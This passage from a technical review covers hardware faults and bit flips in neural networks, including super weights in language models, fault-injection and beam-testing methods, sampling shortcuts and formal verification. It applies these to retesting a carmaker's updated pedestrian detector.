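The super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large input. This produces a very large activation, which reaches the rest of the model through skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. Removing the super weight reduced this activation by 75%. The damaging bit flips that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M also involved one unusually large activation.

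Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights. In two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-2-7B-chat, the super weights were at the same coordinates as in the base models. Yu and colleagues searched the tuned models too, so they would probably have found any new super weight elsewhere. However, matching coordinates do not show that losing the weight does equal damage in both versions.

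Training a new model from scratch moves the super weight, as a comparison of two generations of Llama shows:

| Model | How it relates to the others | Layer (from 0) | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | trained from scratch | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | trained from scratch, nearly the same design | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | tuned from Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |

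In both generations, the super weight was in an early layer's down projection (the matrix that converts the feed-forward block's output back to the model's standard width), even when its coordinates changed. A tester could therefore search a retrained model's early down projections first, but would have to find the exact weight again.

Some bit flips have nearly the same effect as setting a weight to zero. In a floating-point weight between about 0.00003 and 2, flipping bit 27, 28 or 29 divides the weight by at least 65,536. This is usually harmless in an ordinary weight, but in a super weight it would do about as much damage as removing the weight.

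Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether the locations of these weights depend on the input. They ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, a small open language model, and recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes. Nine weights did so for every sample, and the next most consistent weight did so for only 63% of samples.

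They also set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In five other models, which had no published coordinates, they zeroed the largest weights instead and measured no effect. These models may still have super weights, since the one in Llama-7B is not its largest weight either. The base model's coordinates are therefore a better way to find super weights in a tuned model than weight size.

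Some updates leave the super weights unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter that changes only the attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. It raised OLMo-1B's accuracy on school science questions from 61% to about 67% without changing the down projections, which contain the super weights. The researchers also argue that ordinary training changes super weights only in small steps, because the training error is so sensitive to them.

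An adapter could create critical positions of its own, but they found no sign of this. Accuracy was the same when they froze the 1,000 positions that the adapter had changed most and continued training. They did not corrupt those positions in that test, so a bit flip there could still do harm.

### Searching with different data

An attacker or tester searching for a network's most damaging weights has to run some data through it. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched language models with each of four public datasets and found nearly the same damaging weights each time. In Llama-2-13B, the search sometimes selected extra weights, but the first two were always the same.

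The locations also mattered for tasks not used in the search. Using only school science questions, Almalky and colleagues found one bit in a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B that, when flipped, raised perplexity on encyclopaedia text from 13.8 to 665. Flipping it also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

The search method makes some of this agreement likely because it scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it receives. The weights do not depend on the dataset, and a language model's most extreme activations tend to appear in the same places for almost any input.

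A similar result holds for whole sections of larger models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each word. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small set of critical experts stayed almost the same whether the input was English, Chinese, mathematics or computer code. When the researchers removed these experts from two reasoning models, the models repeated themselves and could no longer reason.

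Almalky and colleagues claim that the list of damaging locations stays the same after fine-tuning, but they tested only different tasks on unchanged models. Wang and colleagues' vision-language study provides a small test of the claim because it included the same search method among its five. Of the 64 locations the method chose in Llama-2-7B, five reduced accuracy by at least 10% in that model, and four or five did so in each model derived from it. These totals fit the claim, but they are weak evidence for it because so few locations were damaging.

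### Vulnerable bits in program code

A compiler can turn a trained network into a standalone program that stores the instructions for each layer separately from the weights. Some damaging bits are in those instructions, which stay the same if an update replaces only the weights.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, flipped bits in the instructions of programs compiled from neural networks. They called a bit vulnerable if flipping it made a classifier no better than random guessing. They trained each network design on three image datasets, which gave three sets of weights, and looked for bits that were vulnerable with all three. For ResNet50, compiled with the Glow compiler, they found 5,223 such bits, about half of the 10,296 vulnerable bits in the CIFAR-10 version. About 2.5% of the instruction bits in that version were vulnerable, so chance alone would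 have produced almost no overlap.

Many of these flips do damage that depends little on the weights. A flipped bit can change the address a layer reads its input from, or make a condition always false so the program skips part of the calculation. But about half of the vulnerable bits did not persist even though the instructions were identical, so the weights and the task still affect which bits are vulnerable. For an 8-bit version of GoogLeNet, only about 17% of the vulnerable bits in its CIFAR-10 version persisted.

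Chen and colleagues then trained ten networks of the same design on different artificial datasets and kept the bits that were vulnerable in all of them. About 70% of these bits were also vulnerable in a network they had not used in the search, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random.

These predictions depend on the compiler as well as the design. Turning off one set of optimisations increased ResNet50's instructions from 311,808 to 809,744 bits, so the old addresses would no longer refer to the same instructions. A carmaker that recompiles its detector with each update could lose this overlap even if the weights barely change.

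### Using an old list on a new network

The old list is a good starting point for testing a fine-tuned network. Testing 64 known locations takes only 64 injections, and the results for Mistral-7B suggest that most of them could still be damaging. If the carmaker fine-tunes its pedestrian detector, it could retest the worst bits from the previous version within minutes and protect those that still cause failures. However, these studies tested only image classifiers and language models, not object detectors.

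The list cannot show that the other locations are safe. Wang and colleagues flipped only the bits they had selected in the source models, so their tests could not detect any new damaging locations that further training had created in a derived model.

Even for an unchanged network, a list of damaging weights is incomplete. Almalky and colleagues protected the damaging weights they had found in Mistral-7B-v0.3, then searched again and found others that could ruin the model. When they protected those too, they found still more in a third search. Each round required more bit flips than the last, so the protection helped.

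The list also cannot provide a failure rate for random faults. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion stored bits, so a random flip would hit one of 64 listed locations about once in 900 million times. Even if an update made all 64 harmless, the average failure rate would not change noticeably.

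## How hardware and test method change the result for the same network

An engineer who retests an updated network with a different fault-injection tool or on a newer chip changes both the network and the test setup. The change in setup alone can change the measured vulnerability by as much as a factor of ten, because each kind of test corrupts different parts of the system.

### Levels of testing

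Testers can introduce a fault anywhere between the transistors and the finished program. Introducing it closer to the program makes the test faster but less realistic.

| Level | What the tester corrupts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | any exposed part of a real chip | shows only the final output, not where the fault began |
| Circuit or register-transfer simulation | any signal or storage cell in the design | very slow, and requires the chip's design, which GPU makers do not publish |
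| Microarchitecture simulation | registers, caches and other large units | models some units, such as the scheduler, only roughly |
| Instruction level | values that a program's instructions read or write | cannot reach the scheduler and other hidden hardware |
| Application level | weights and activations | ignores how the hardware carries out the calculation |

A register-transfer (RTL) simulation models a chip as storage cells and the logic between them, one clock cycle at a time. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, estimated that testing a single matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) this way would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. In a beam test, the chip runs at full speed, but errors are rare even in the beam. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability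 Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, calculated that giving each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images one hour of beam time would take 5.7 years.

The faster tests can give a different ranking as well as a different score. In *GPU Reliability Assessment*, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ordinary GPU programs by microarchitecture simulation (1,258 machine-days) and by instruction-level injection (10 machine-days). The two methods disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 possible pairs, so the faster method was not much better than chance at predicting the slower method's ordering of a pair. None of these programs was a modern neural network, but researchers use the same two methods on networks.

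### Neutron beams and error correction

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutron beams while the chips ran the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet. The neutrons hit the chips at about a billion times the sea-level rate, but the researchers kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs so that each error almost certainly came from a single particle. They tested only the processor, not the main memory, where a GPU normally keeps a network's weights.

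They called a silent error critical if it changed a classification or detection. On an older GPU, the Tesla K40, they could turn off error correction in the registers and caches:

| Detector | Critical share of silent errors, correction off | Correction on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |

The share of silent errors that were critical rose mainly because error correction removed so many harmless ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2022), Rech, one of the researchers on the beam study, says there were about ten times as many silent errors without correction as with it. At that ratio, for every 100 silent errors in YOLOv1 without correction, 8 of them critical, there would be about 10 with correction, 6 of them critical.

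The beam study gives conflicting figures for how much error correction lowered the total silent error rate. One passage mentions a tenfold reduction, but another reports only 14% to 22%. If the smaller figure were right, error correction would have increased YOLOv1's critical errors sixfold, which is hard to believe.

Crashes outnumbered silent errors in every configuration, and error correction increased crashes by up to 30%. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in a stored value, but if it detects two, it stops the program. The effect depends on the type of crash. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and Cazzaniga, 2021) found that error correction prevented up to 92% of crashes from illegal memory addresses on the K40's generation of GPUs and up to 98% on a newer generation, but caused more launch failures.

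### What a weight-flip simulation misses

A particle that hits memory usually flips one or a few bits, but one that hits the logic can do more damage. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads that share a scheduler, so one fault in the scheduler can corrupt all 32 results. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues irradiated GPUs during matrix multiplication, most faulty results contained several wrong numbers, sometimes in a rectangular block. Error correction removed mainly the single wrong numbers and the wrong rows or columns, leaving the blocks, which are potentially the most harmful to a neural network.

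The researchers then tried to reproduce the beam results by injecting faults into YOLOv3's instructions. They used four fault models: a single bit flip, a random value in one thread, random values across a group of 32 threads, and zeros across such a group. With all four combined, critical errors were 8.66 times as common in FP32 as with single bit flips alone, and 3.53 times as common in FP16. The combined models also produced a share of critical errors close to the beam's. However, they injected faults only on video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, and those frames may be more vulnerable than most.

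The fault model affected which number format looked safer. Single bit flips altered YOLOv3's output more often in FP16 (9.3% of injections) than in FP32 (2.9%). But random values in one thread caused critical errors more often in FP32 (39.0%) than in FP16 (26.9%).

A simulation that flips one weight bit at a time therefore mostly tests faults that a GPU with error correction would repair. Flipping several bits avoids that problem, but neither kind of simulation tests what happens when a block of activations is wrong. After retraining, the carmaker's detector might tolerate weight flips as well as before but corrupted blocks less well. These beam experiments cannot show how likely that is, because none compared two trained versions of the same network.

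### When the ranking of defences changes

In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) tested three software defences at both the application and the instruction level. The defences were Ranger, which limits value ranges; Swap ReLU6, which replaces ReLU with ReLU6; and Adaptive Clipper, which limits activations and fine-tunes the weights. At the instruction level, the researchers simulated stuck-at faults in a GPU's registers or arithmetic units. They counted how often each stuck bit changed a value and converted the count to a bit error rate (BER). At the application level, they flipped bits in the network's weights at similar rates.

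The table shows accuracy under faults in the highest band of error rates, around 0.00001:

| Version | ResNet18, weight flips | ResNet18, arithmetic faults | LeNet5, weight flips | LeNet5, arithmetic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 30.66% | 67.27% | 75.54% | 86.20% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 41.26% | 50.35% | 95.01% | 91.63% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.64% | 71.70% | 76.35% | 90.51% |
| Ranger | 43.92% | 42.53% | 93.50% | 91.42% |

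In ResNet18, the ranking of the protection methods reversed. Ranger was best under weight flips but worst under arithmetic faults, where it fell almost 25 percentage points below the unprotected network. This may be because Ranger's range checks also run on the faulty hardware. Swap ReLU6 went from last to first, but its accuracy without faults was only 72.80%, compared with 88.14% for the original network.

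Esposito and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that the test level completely changes the ranking of defences. In LeNet5, the order was the same in both tests. In ResNet18, Ranger was the best under both kinds of fault when the error rate was ten times lower. In MobileNetV2, the best defence changed from Swap ReLU6 to Ranger. However, the fault-free accuracies of two protected versions of MobileNetV2 differ between the tests, so the researchers may not have used the same weights in both.

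As expected, the application-level tests produced no crashes, whereas up to 47.5% of the register faults in MobileNetV2 caused one.

### A faster way to simulate the hardware

*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) combines software with RTL simulation to avoid most of the time that RTL simulation takes. The tool runs the network in ordinary software until it reaches the calculation chosen for the fault. It then sends one small block of that calculation to an RTL model of a systolic array, a grid of simple multiply-and-add units that pass values to their neighbours. The tool injects the fault there, puts the result back into the network and finishes the run in software. On average, this took only 6% longer than injecting faults in software alone and was 569 times as fast as an RTL simulation of the whole chip.

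Researchers injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. On average, 2.98% of faults injected in software changed the prediction, compared with 0.55% of those injected in a register-transfer level (RTL) model of the hardware. Part of the reason may be that a flipped input in software affects every calculation that uses it, while a flip in a register in the hardware's grid of computing units affects only the units that the value has yet to reach.

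The gap was far from constant across networks:

| Network | Software injection | RTL injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |

In software fault injection, DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, appeared almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, but in the RTL model MobileNetV2 was slightly more vulnerable. GoogLeNet and ResNet50 appeared equally vulnerable in software, but GoogLeNet was 1.8 times as vulnerable as ResNet50 in the RTL model. Dividing a software result by five would therefore give the wrong answer for most of these networks.

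Simple injection overstated the danger here, whereas single bit flips understated it on the GPUs in the beam study. The studies measured different hardware and faults, so they don't contradict each other. But an engineer can't assume that a simple test will overstate the danger rather than understate it.

### Permanent faults and individual chips

Chips of the same design are all subject to the same possible soft errors, so a result from one chip is a reasonable guide to the others. Permanent faults, however, vary from chip to chip because manufacturing defects leave each one with its own pattern of broken parts, called a fault map.

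Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *eFAT*, studied chips that can bypass a broken multiplier, so that its products count as zero. In a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, each multiplier would process about 15 weights in turn from a layer with a million weights, so bypassing a broken one would remove about 15 weights from the layer. After an update, it would remove the weights in the same positions, but their values, and perhaps their importance, would have changed.

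Fault-aware training can adapt a network to these gaps, but some chips need more of it than others. In *Reduce*, Hanif and Shafique retrained the classifier VGG11 for simulated chips with randomly placed faults. The number of training epochs needed to reach a given accuracy varied even between chips with the same share of broken multipliers. They recommend planning for the largest number seen in repeated trials, because training for the average number leaves some chips short of the target accuracy.

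The number of broken multipliers is therefore not enough to predict how well a network will run on a chip. The tester has to assess each set of weights with each chip's fault map. If the carmaker had 1,000 cars with faulty chips and sent out ten updates, it would have 10,000 combinations to assess. Sending the same new weights to the whole fleet would also probably undo any earlier adaptation to individual chips.

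Retraining a network for each chip takes a long time when there are many chips. One epoch of training for VGG16 on ImageNet took about 150 minutes on Hanif and Shafique's machine, so one epoch for each of 100 chips would take over ten days. Training one network for several chips could save time, but that network has to tolerate all their faults at once. If two chips each have faults in 5% of their multipliers, and the faults are unrelated, the combined fault rate is 9.75%. Because the amount of retraining needed rises steeply with the fault rate, sharing a network usually saves time only if the chips have many of the same faults.

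### What a before-and-after comparison must hold constant

To measure the effect of new weights, the carmaker has to run both versions of its detector on the same hardware with the same protection switched on. For permanent faults, both runs must use the same fault map as well as the same chip model.

The compiler and software libraries affect the result because they determine which circuits perform the computation. Many GPUs can multiply matrices either in their general arithmetic units or in tensor cores, which are specialised for this task. On a Tesla V100, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that using tensor cores raised the silent error rate of matrix multiplication by about 20% in FP32 but slightly lowered it in FP16. If a new library version switched between the two types of circuit, the resulting change in error rate could hide a small effect of retraining or be mistaken for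 one.

The number format also has to stay the same, including the rule for calculating the quantisation scale. The scale itself should be free to change, because it is part of the effect the carmaker wants to measure.

The fault model has to specify which parts of the system can fail as well as how. Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested versions of a small FP32 tensor core with four methods and found that between 5.3% and 87% of faults altered the result. They attribute part of this range to the methods including different numbers of storage cells.

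The choice of test images can have an even larger effect. Ahmadilivani and colleagues ran two vision transformers in a neutron beam, using sets of 32 images. The images on which the networks were least confident produced an average of 7.79 times as many critical errors as randomly chosen images, and up to 22 times as many. The exact factors are uncertain because the reported rates and average neutron dose imply only about 27 critical errors for a typical low-confidence set and between two and five for a random one. Their software simulations support the general finding. Fault injections caused critical errors 51.30% of the time on the images with the lowest confidence and 1.49% of the time on those with the highest.

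Both versions of the detector should therefore process the same images. If the carmaker picked the least confident images for each version separately, it would be comparing different test sets. If retraining makes the detector more confident on the same images and failures become rarer, that is a real effect of the new weights. But a beam test could easily miss this effect, because with about 27 errors for each version, the error rates would have to differ by a factor of about 1.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

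Two test results can be compared only if their metrics count the same events. *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,018 soft errors in a neutron test of a chip that runs neural networks. All but about four were changes in recognition accuracy or running time, and some of these changes were improvements, so the total cannot be compared with a count of missed pedestrians.

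If an update has to ship with a new compiler or chip, the carmaker can also test the old weights on the new system. Comparing the old weights' results on the old and new systems shows the effect of the system change. Comparing the old and new weights on the new system shows the effect of retraining on that system.

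## Ways to shorten or reuse an assessment after an update

If an old result may not hold for new weights, the carmaker has to test every version of its detector, and the cost depends on how much detail it wants. The standard sample-size formula asks for 9,604 injections to estimate one failure rate for the whole network, with a 1% margin of error at 95% confidence. A separate failure rate for every bit position in every layer needs a separate sample for each. For a network with 50 layers of 32-bit weights, that makes:

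9,604 × 32 × 50 = 15,366,400 injections

At the speed of the 37-day campaign on ResNet-20, this would take about 33 days, and ResNet-20 is a very small network.

The simplest way to shorten an assessment is to skip the bits that rarely matter. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes injecting faults into only the sign bit and the eight exponent bits, which would reduce the total to about 4.3 million injections. This shortcut should remain valid after most updates, because flipping a fraction bit changes any weight by at most half its value. The resulting failure rate applies only to those nine bits. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, the failure rate for a flip in a random bit is 9/32 of the measured rate.

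### Sampling by value

Bires and colleagues save far more with TreeFI, which sorts the values in a network before sampling them. Flipping the same bit multiplies some values and divides others, so a sample that ignores the values spends many injections on flips with a predictable outcome. TreeFI works in five steps:

1. It collects the values in each layer and counts how often each occurs, grouping values that differ by less than 0.0001. It reads weights directly from the network, but has to run a set of images to collect activations.
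2. For each layer and bit position, it calculates how much the flip would change each value. A regression tree, a simple model that splits a range where the outcome changes most, then divides the values into intervals with similar changes. There are at most about 15 intervals.
3. It gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, which rises with the average size of the change and falls with the largest fault-free value in the layer.
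4. It divides the injections among the intervals in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of the layer's values in the interval.
5. It injects the faults, measures the share of changed predictions in each interval, and averages these shares using W as the weighting.

The square root is largest when r is 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. If 90% of a layer's values are in an interval with a risk score of 0.01 and the other 10% are in one with a score of 0.5, the second interval receives about 36% of the injections.

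Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with an earlier method that adjusts the sample for each layer and bit but ignores the values. They targeted a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence for both methods.

| Network | Faults in | Earlier method | TreeFI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | activations | 740,354 | 34,934 | 21.2 times |
| DeiT-Small | activations | 1,749,489 | 24,254 | 72.1 times |
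| ResNet8 | weights | 753,050 | 79,426 | 9.5 times |
| RepVGG-A0 (10 layers) | weights | 1,108,540 | 62,063 | 17.9 times |
| DeiT-Tiny (6 layers) | weights | 310,446 | 48,465 | 6.4 times |

The 72-fold reduction is the best case. The reduction is smaller for weights than for activations because weight values vary less. Even so, the ResNet8 weight campaign took an hour and a half instead of over 14 hours.

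To check the accuracy, Bires and colleagues also injected every possible activation fault into ResNet8, and TreeFI's errors stayed within the 1% target. That accuracy depends on the risk scores, which TreeFI calculates before injecting any faults. If the scores underestimate the risk of flips in some interval, TreeFI injects too few faults there. Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of the two settings that control the scores, and 28 of them missed the target. Their recommended settings met it comfortably, but they could check those settings against exhaustive results, which the carmaker would not have.

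New weights require new value counts. For stored weights, these take seconds, and the injections take nearly all the time. The carmaker could still use failure rates from the old campaign to decide where to inject in the fourth step, though Bires and colleagues did not test this. Those rates are probably a better guide than a score based only on the size of the change. A poor guide makes the new estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that every interval gets some injections and the carmaker calculates the margin of error from the new results.

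### Calculating how much error a neuron tolerates

Another way to reduce the number of fault injections is to calculate how large an error must be to change the network's prediction. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) searches for the smallest increase and the smallest decrease in a neuron's output that change the prediction. In the paper's worked example, a neuron's output can fall by up to 5.39 without changing the prediction. With these thresholds, the program can check all 32 bits by arithmetic. It flips each bit, calculates the change in the neuron's output and compares it with the thresholds.

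DeepVigor took an average of 9.1 runs per neuron to find the thresholds, about 3.5 times fewer than the 32 needed for exhaustive injection, which flips every bit. In tests on six networks, at least 99.9% of the faults it classed as harmful or harmless behaved as predicted. This figure excludes an intermediate range, in which a fault may be harmful for some images and not others.

Accuracy was just as high on images that the analysis had not used. However, the researchers analysed each of the six networks separately and never applied one network's thresholds to another. Retraining changes the decision margins and the later weights, so it would change the thresholds too.

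*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) made the method much faster by rounding each error to a power of two and analysing only a sample of the neurons. With a tenth of the channels (groups of neurons that share weights), analysing ResNet-34 took 46 minutes on one data-centre GPU, whereas analysing every channel and neuron took 18.5 days. Across six networks, the sampled version needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than the best statistical fault injection method in the paper's comparison.

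Before sampling, the estimated failure rates for individual channels differed from full fault injection by 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points on average. That meets the researchers' target of 1% but is large relative to the failure rates they report for whole networks, which are 1.19% to 2.76%. Averaging over many channels should cancel some of this discrepancy, but some may remain because the method counts every very large error as harmful, which can only raise the estimate. If it overestimates by the same amount before and after an update, the difference between the two estimates could still be useful. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the method covers only single bit flips in the FP32 weights and activations of convolutional layers.

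### Predicting harmful bits and searching for the worst ones

A carmaker with a large record of past fault injections could train a second, smaller model to predict which bits are harmful. Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys did this for LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs* (2023). They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are the bit's position and the weight's sign, layer, filter and output channel.

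The predictor needed about 292,000 injections as training data for LeNet-5 and 2.1 million for ResNet-18, so it saves no work on the first version of a network. Its overall accuracy is also misleading because harmful bits are rare. In an 8-bit LeNet-5, where only 0.29% of the tested bits were harmful, the ordinary random forest classified 99.7% of the bits correctly but missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. A version that gives rare cases more weight missed almost none but wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless bits, which is a good tradeoff for someone deciding which weights to protect.

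Traiola and colleagues trained the predictor on 70% of the injections into a network and tested it on the other 30%, so they did not test it on new weights. Bit position and sign would probably remain useful after an update. The filter and channel numbers might too after light fine-tuning, but in a network trained from a new random seed, the filter with the same number may have a different function. The carmaker could check whether the old predictor still works by injecting a few thousand faults into the new version and comparing the results with the predictions.

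*RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026) searches for the smallest set of bit flips that ruins a language model. It first ranks the weights by a mixture of their size and gradient, and keeps the highest. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, then builds a fault set by adding and removing weights, and flips the top bit of each weight in the set. The program is rewarded for small sets that do a lot of damage. On average, 5.4 flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of three 8-bit models on a multiple-choice test to about 0.25%. Random guessing would score far higher, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

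Khalil and colleagues report that RIFT found 91.7% of critical faults in 187 CPU hours, while random injection found 65.3% in 1,000 hours. These figures support the claim that RIFT is faster more strongly than the claim that it finds most critical faults, because the researchers do not explain how they counted the total. They could not have listed every critical fault, since a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has about 10^52 possible combinations of five bit flips.

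RIFT ran a new search for each of the three models and did not test one model's fault set on another. But one of its experiments suggests that a good starting point would shorten the search. Starting from random weights, the search needed 890 rounds of training to find a similarly small set, compared with 50 when it started from the ranked list. Since damaging locations often persist after fine-tuning, the previous version's fault set might be an even better start. RIFT would still give the carmaker only a worst case, not a failure rate for random faults.

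### Testing whether an update made the network worse

The carmaker may only need to know whether the update has raised the overall rate of silent data corruption (SDC). Suppose the old rate was 1.0% and the carmaker wants to detect a rise to 1.2%. It chooses a two-sided significance level of 5%, so an update that changes nothing will look like a change one time in 20. It also chooses 80% power, which means that it will detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The number of injections needed in each version is:

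n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.012, this is 7.84 × 0.021756 / 0.000004, or about 42,600. At the speed of TreeFI's campaign on DeiT-Tiny's weights, that would take about 14 hours per version, which is practical for most updates.

The injections have to be independent. Testing one flipped weight on 1,000 images does not count as 1,000 injections, because a flip that makes the weight enormous will probably corrupt the outputs for most of the images. Each of the 42,600 injections should use its own randomly chosen fault site and image.

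The carmaker can often manage with fewer by using the same sites and images for both versions. A site that causes a failure in both versions, or in neither, says nothing about the change, so only the sites with different outcomes matter. If d is the share of such sites, the number needed is:

n = 7.84 × (d − 0.002²) / 0.002²

| Fails only in the new version | Fails only in the old version | d | Sites needed |
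|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% | about 7,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | about 11,800 |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | about 19,600 |
| 1.19% | 0.99% | 2.18% | about 42,600 |

In every row, the SDC rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. In the last row, a failure in one version makes a failure in the other no more likely, and the saving disappears. Networks trained from different random seeds may come close to this case, whereas a lightly fine-tuned network should be nearer the top of the table. The carmaker won't know d in advance, but could estimate it roughly from a first batch of a few thousand sites.

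If the carmaker saved the fault sites, images and outcomes from the old campaign, it can repeat the same tests on the new version without rerunning the old one. But the saved sites must be a random sample of all possible fault sites, because retesting only the sites that failed before could never show a rise in the failure rate.

This test misses one real rise in five, so failing to detect a rise does not show that there was none. A safety engineer may instead want evidence that the rate has risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate is still 1.0%, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,600 independent injections per version, again with 80% power. Reusing the same sites reduces this number too.

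### Limits on activation values

Some protections carry over to new weights without any fault injections. If the hardware or software keeps an activation between 0 and 6, no fault in an earlier layer can change it by more than 6. This holds for any weights, as long as the limit works correctly.

A limit on activations guarantees a maximum error at one point in the network, but the effect of that error on the next layer depends on the weights, which an update can change. If the activation feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.2, the fault can change the next sum by at most 1.2. If an update raises that weight to 0.5, the largest possible change rises to 3. The limit therefore does not guarantee a failure rate.

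The benefit can also differ between networks that do the same job. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) reports that Ranger's threefold and fiftyfold improvements were both in networks that steer cars, and left SDC rates of 7.35% and 0.49% respectively. These rates exclude faults in the last fully connected layer, which are harder to mask.

The carmaker can check whether Ranger's limits still fit after an update by running its validation images through the new version and counting how many activations exceed the limits. If many do, the old limits would distort normal predictions. Raising them would avoid that but allow larger errors.

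### Proofs about bit flips

Fault injection can only sample the possible combinations of faults and inputs. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network's prediction stays the same for every fault and input in a defined set. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that does this for bit flips in one stored parameter at a time.

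Suppose a 4-bit weight has the value −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one bit turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. BFAVerifier replaces the weight with ranges that contain all these values, then calculates upper and lower bounds on each of the network's final scores. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, no single flip in that weight can change the prediction. If they are too loose to show this, the tool divides the ranges and tries again, then passes the remaining cases to a slower, exact solver. Covering all the flips with ranges, instead of checking them one at a time, made the first stage up to 30 times faster.

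Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They chose 55 pairs of networks and safety properties that held without faults, and tested each pair with up to one, two or four flipped bits in a single parameter, for a total of 165 cases. The tool proved the property in only 14 cases and found a fault that broke it in 133. The other 18 ran out of time after an hour. The first stage alone had shown that, on average, at least 98% of the parameters were safe. The proof fails if even one parameter is unsafe, but engineers can use the short list of parameters not shown to be safe to decide which ones to protect.

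The results on handwritten digits suggest that such a proof is a poor guide to other networks. With 8-bit weights and one flipped bit, a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons passed on all 20 test images. One with five hidden layers of 50 neurons failed on all 20, although Zhang and colleagues generally found larger networks more robust. Each size was trained only once, so the difference may come from the particular weights as much as from the size.

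The carmaker could not use BFAVerifier on a modern object detector. The largest networks for which Zhang and colleagues give detailed results have about 130,000 parameters, and 54 of 360 cases timed out on the larger of these. They did not cover floating-point networks, which they consider almost always vulnerable. Faults in two parameters at once would be much harder to check, because 130,000 parameters form over 8 billion pairs.

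### Proofs that survive an update

A proof can also cover a range of weights, so that it still holds after any update that stays within that range. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replace every weight with a small interval and prove that the outputs stay within safe limits for all weights in those intervals. They tested this on a network that predicts human movement and keeps learning while in use. Verifying each update took 11.55 seconds from scratch and 0.43 seconds with the intervals and some reuse of earlier work.

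In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) start with a requirement and look for the largest region of weights that provably meets it. They then move any update that falls outside the region back in. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to networks trained by reinforcement learning, clipping each weight at the edge of the region.

These three methods prove how a network behaves on fault-free hardware for a given set of inputs or a given task, but they do not prove that it tolerates hardware faults. Wei and Liu's intervals happen to cover some bit flips, but not the dangerous ones. If an interval extends about 0.0025 on either side of an FP32 weight of 0.3, it covers flips in the lowest 17 of the weight's 32 bits. A flip in any higher bit moves the weight outside the interval.

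An update that leaves the region needs a new proof, but the old proof can speed up the search for it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool for updated networks with the same architecture. A verifier often has to split a problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and it spends much of its time finding useful splits. IVAN starts with the splits from the old network's proof, leaving out those that did not help. In a small example, IVAN needed three calculations, compared with nine for a proof from scratch.

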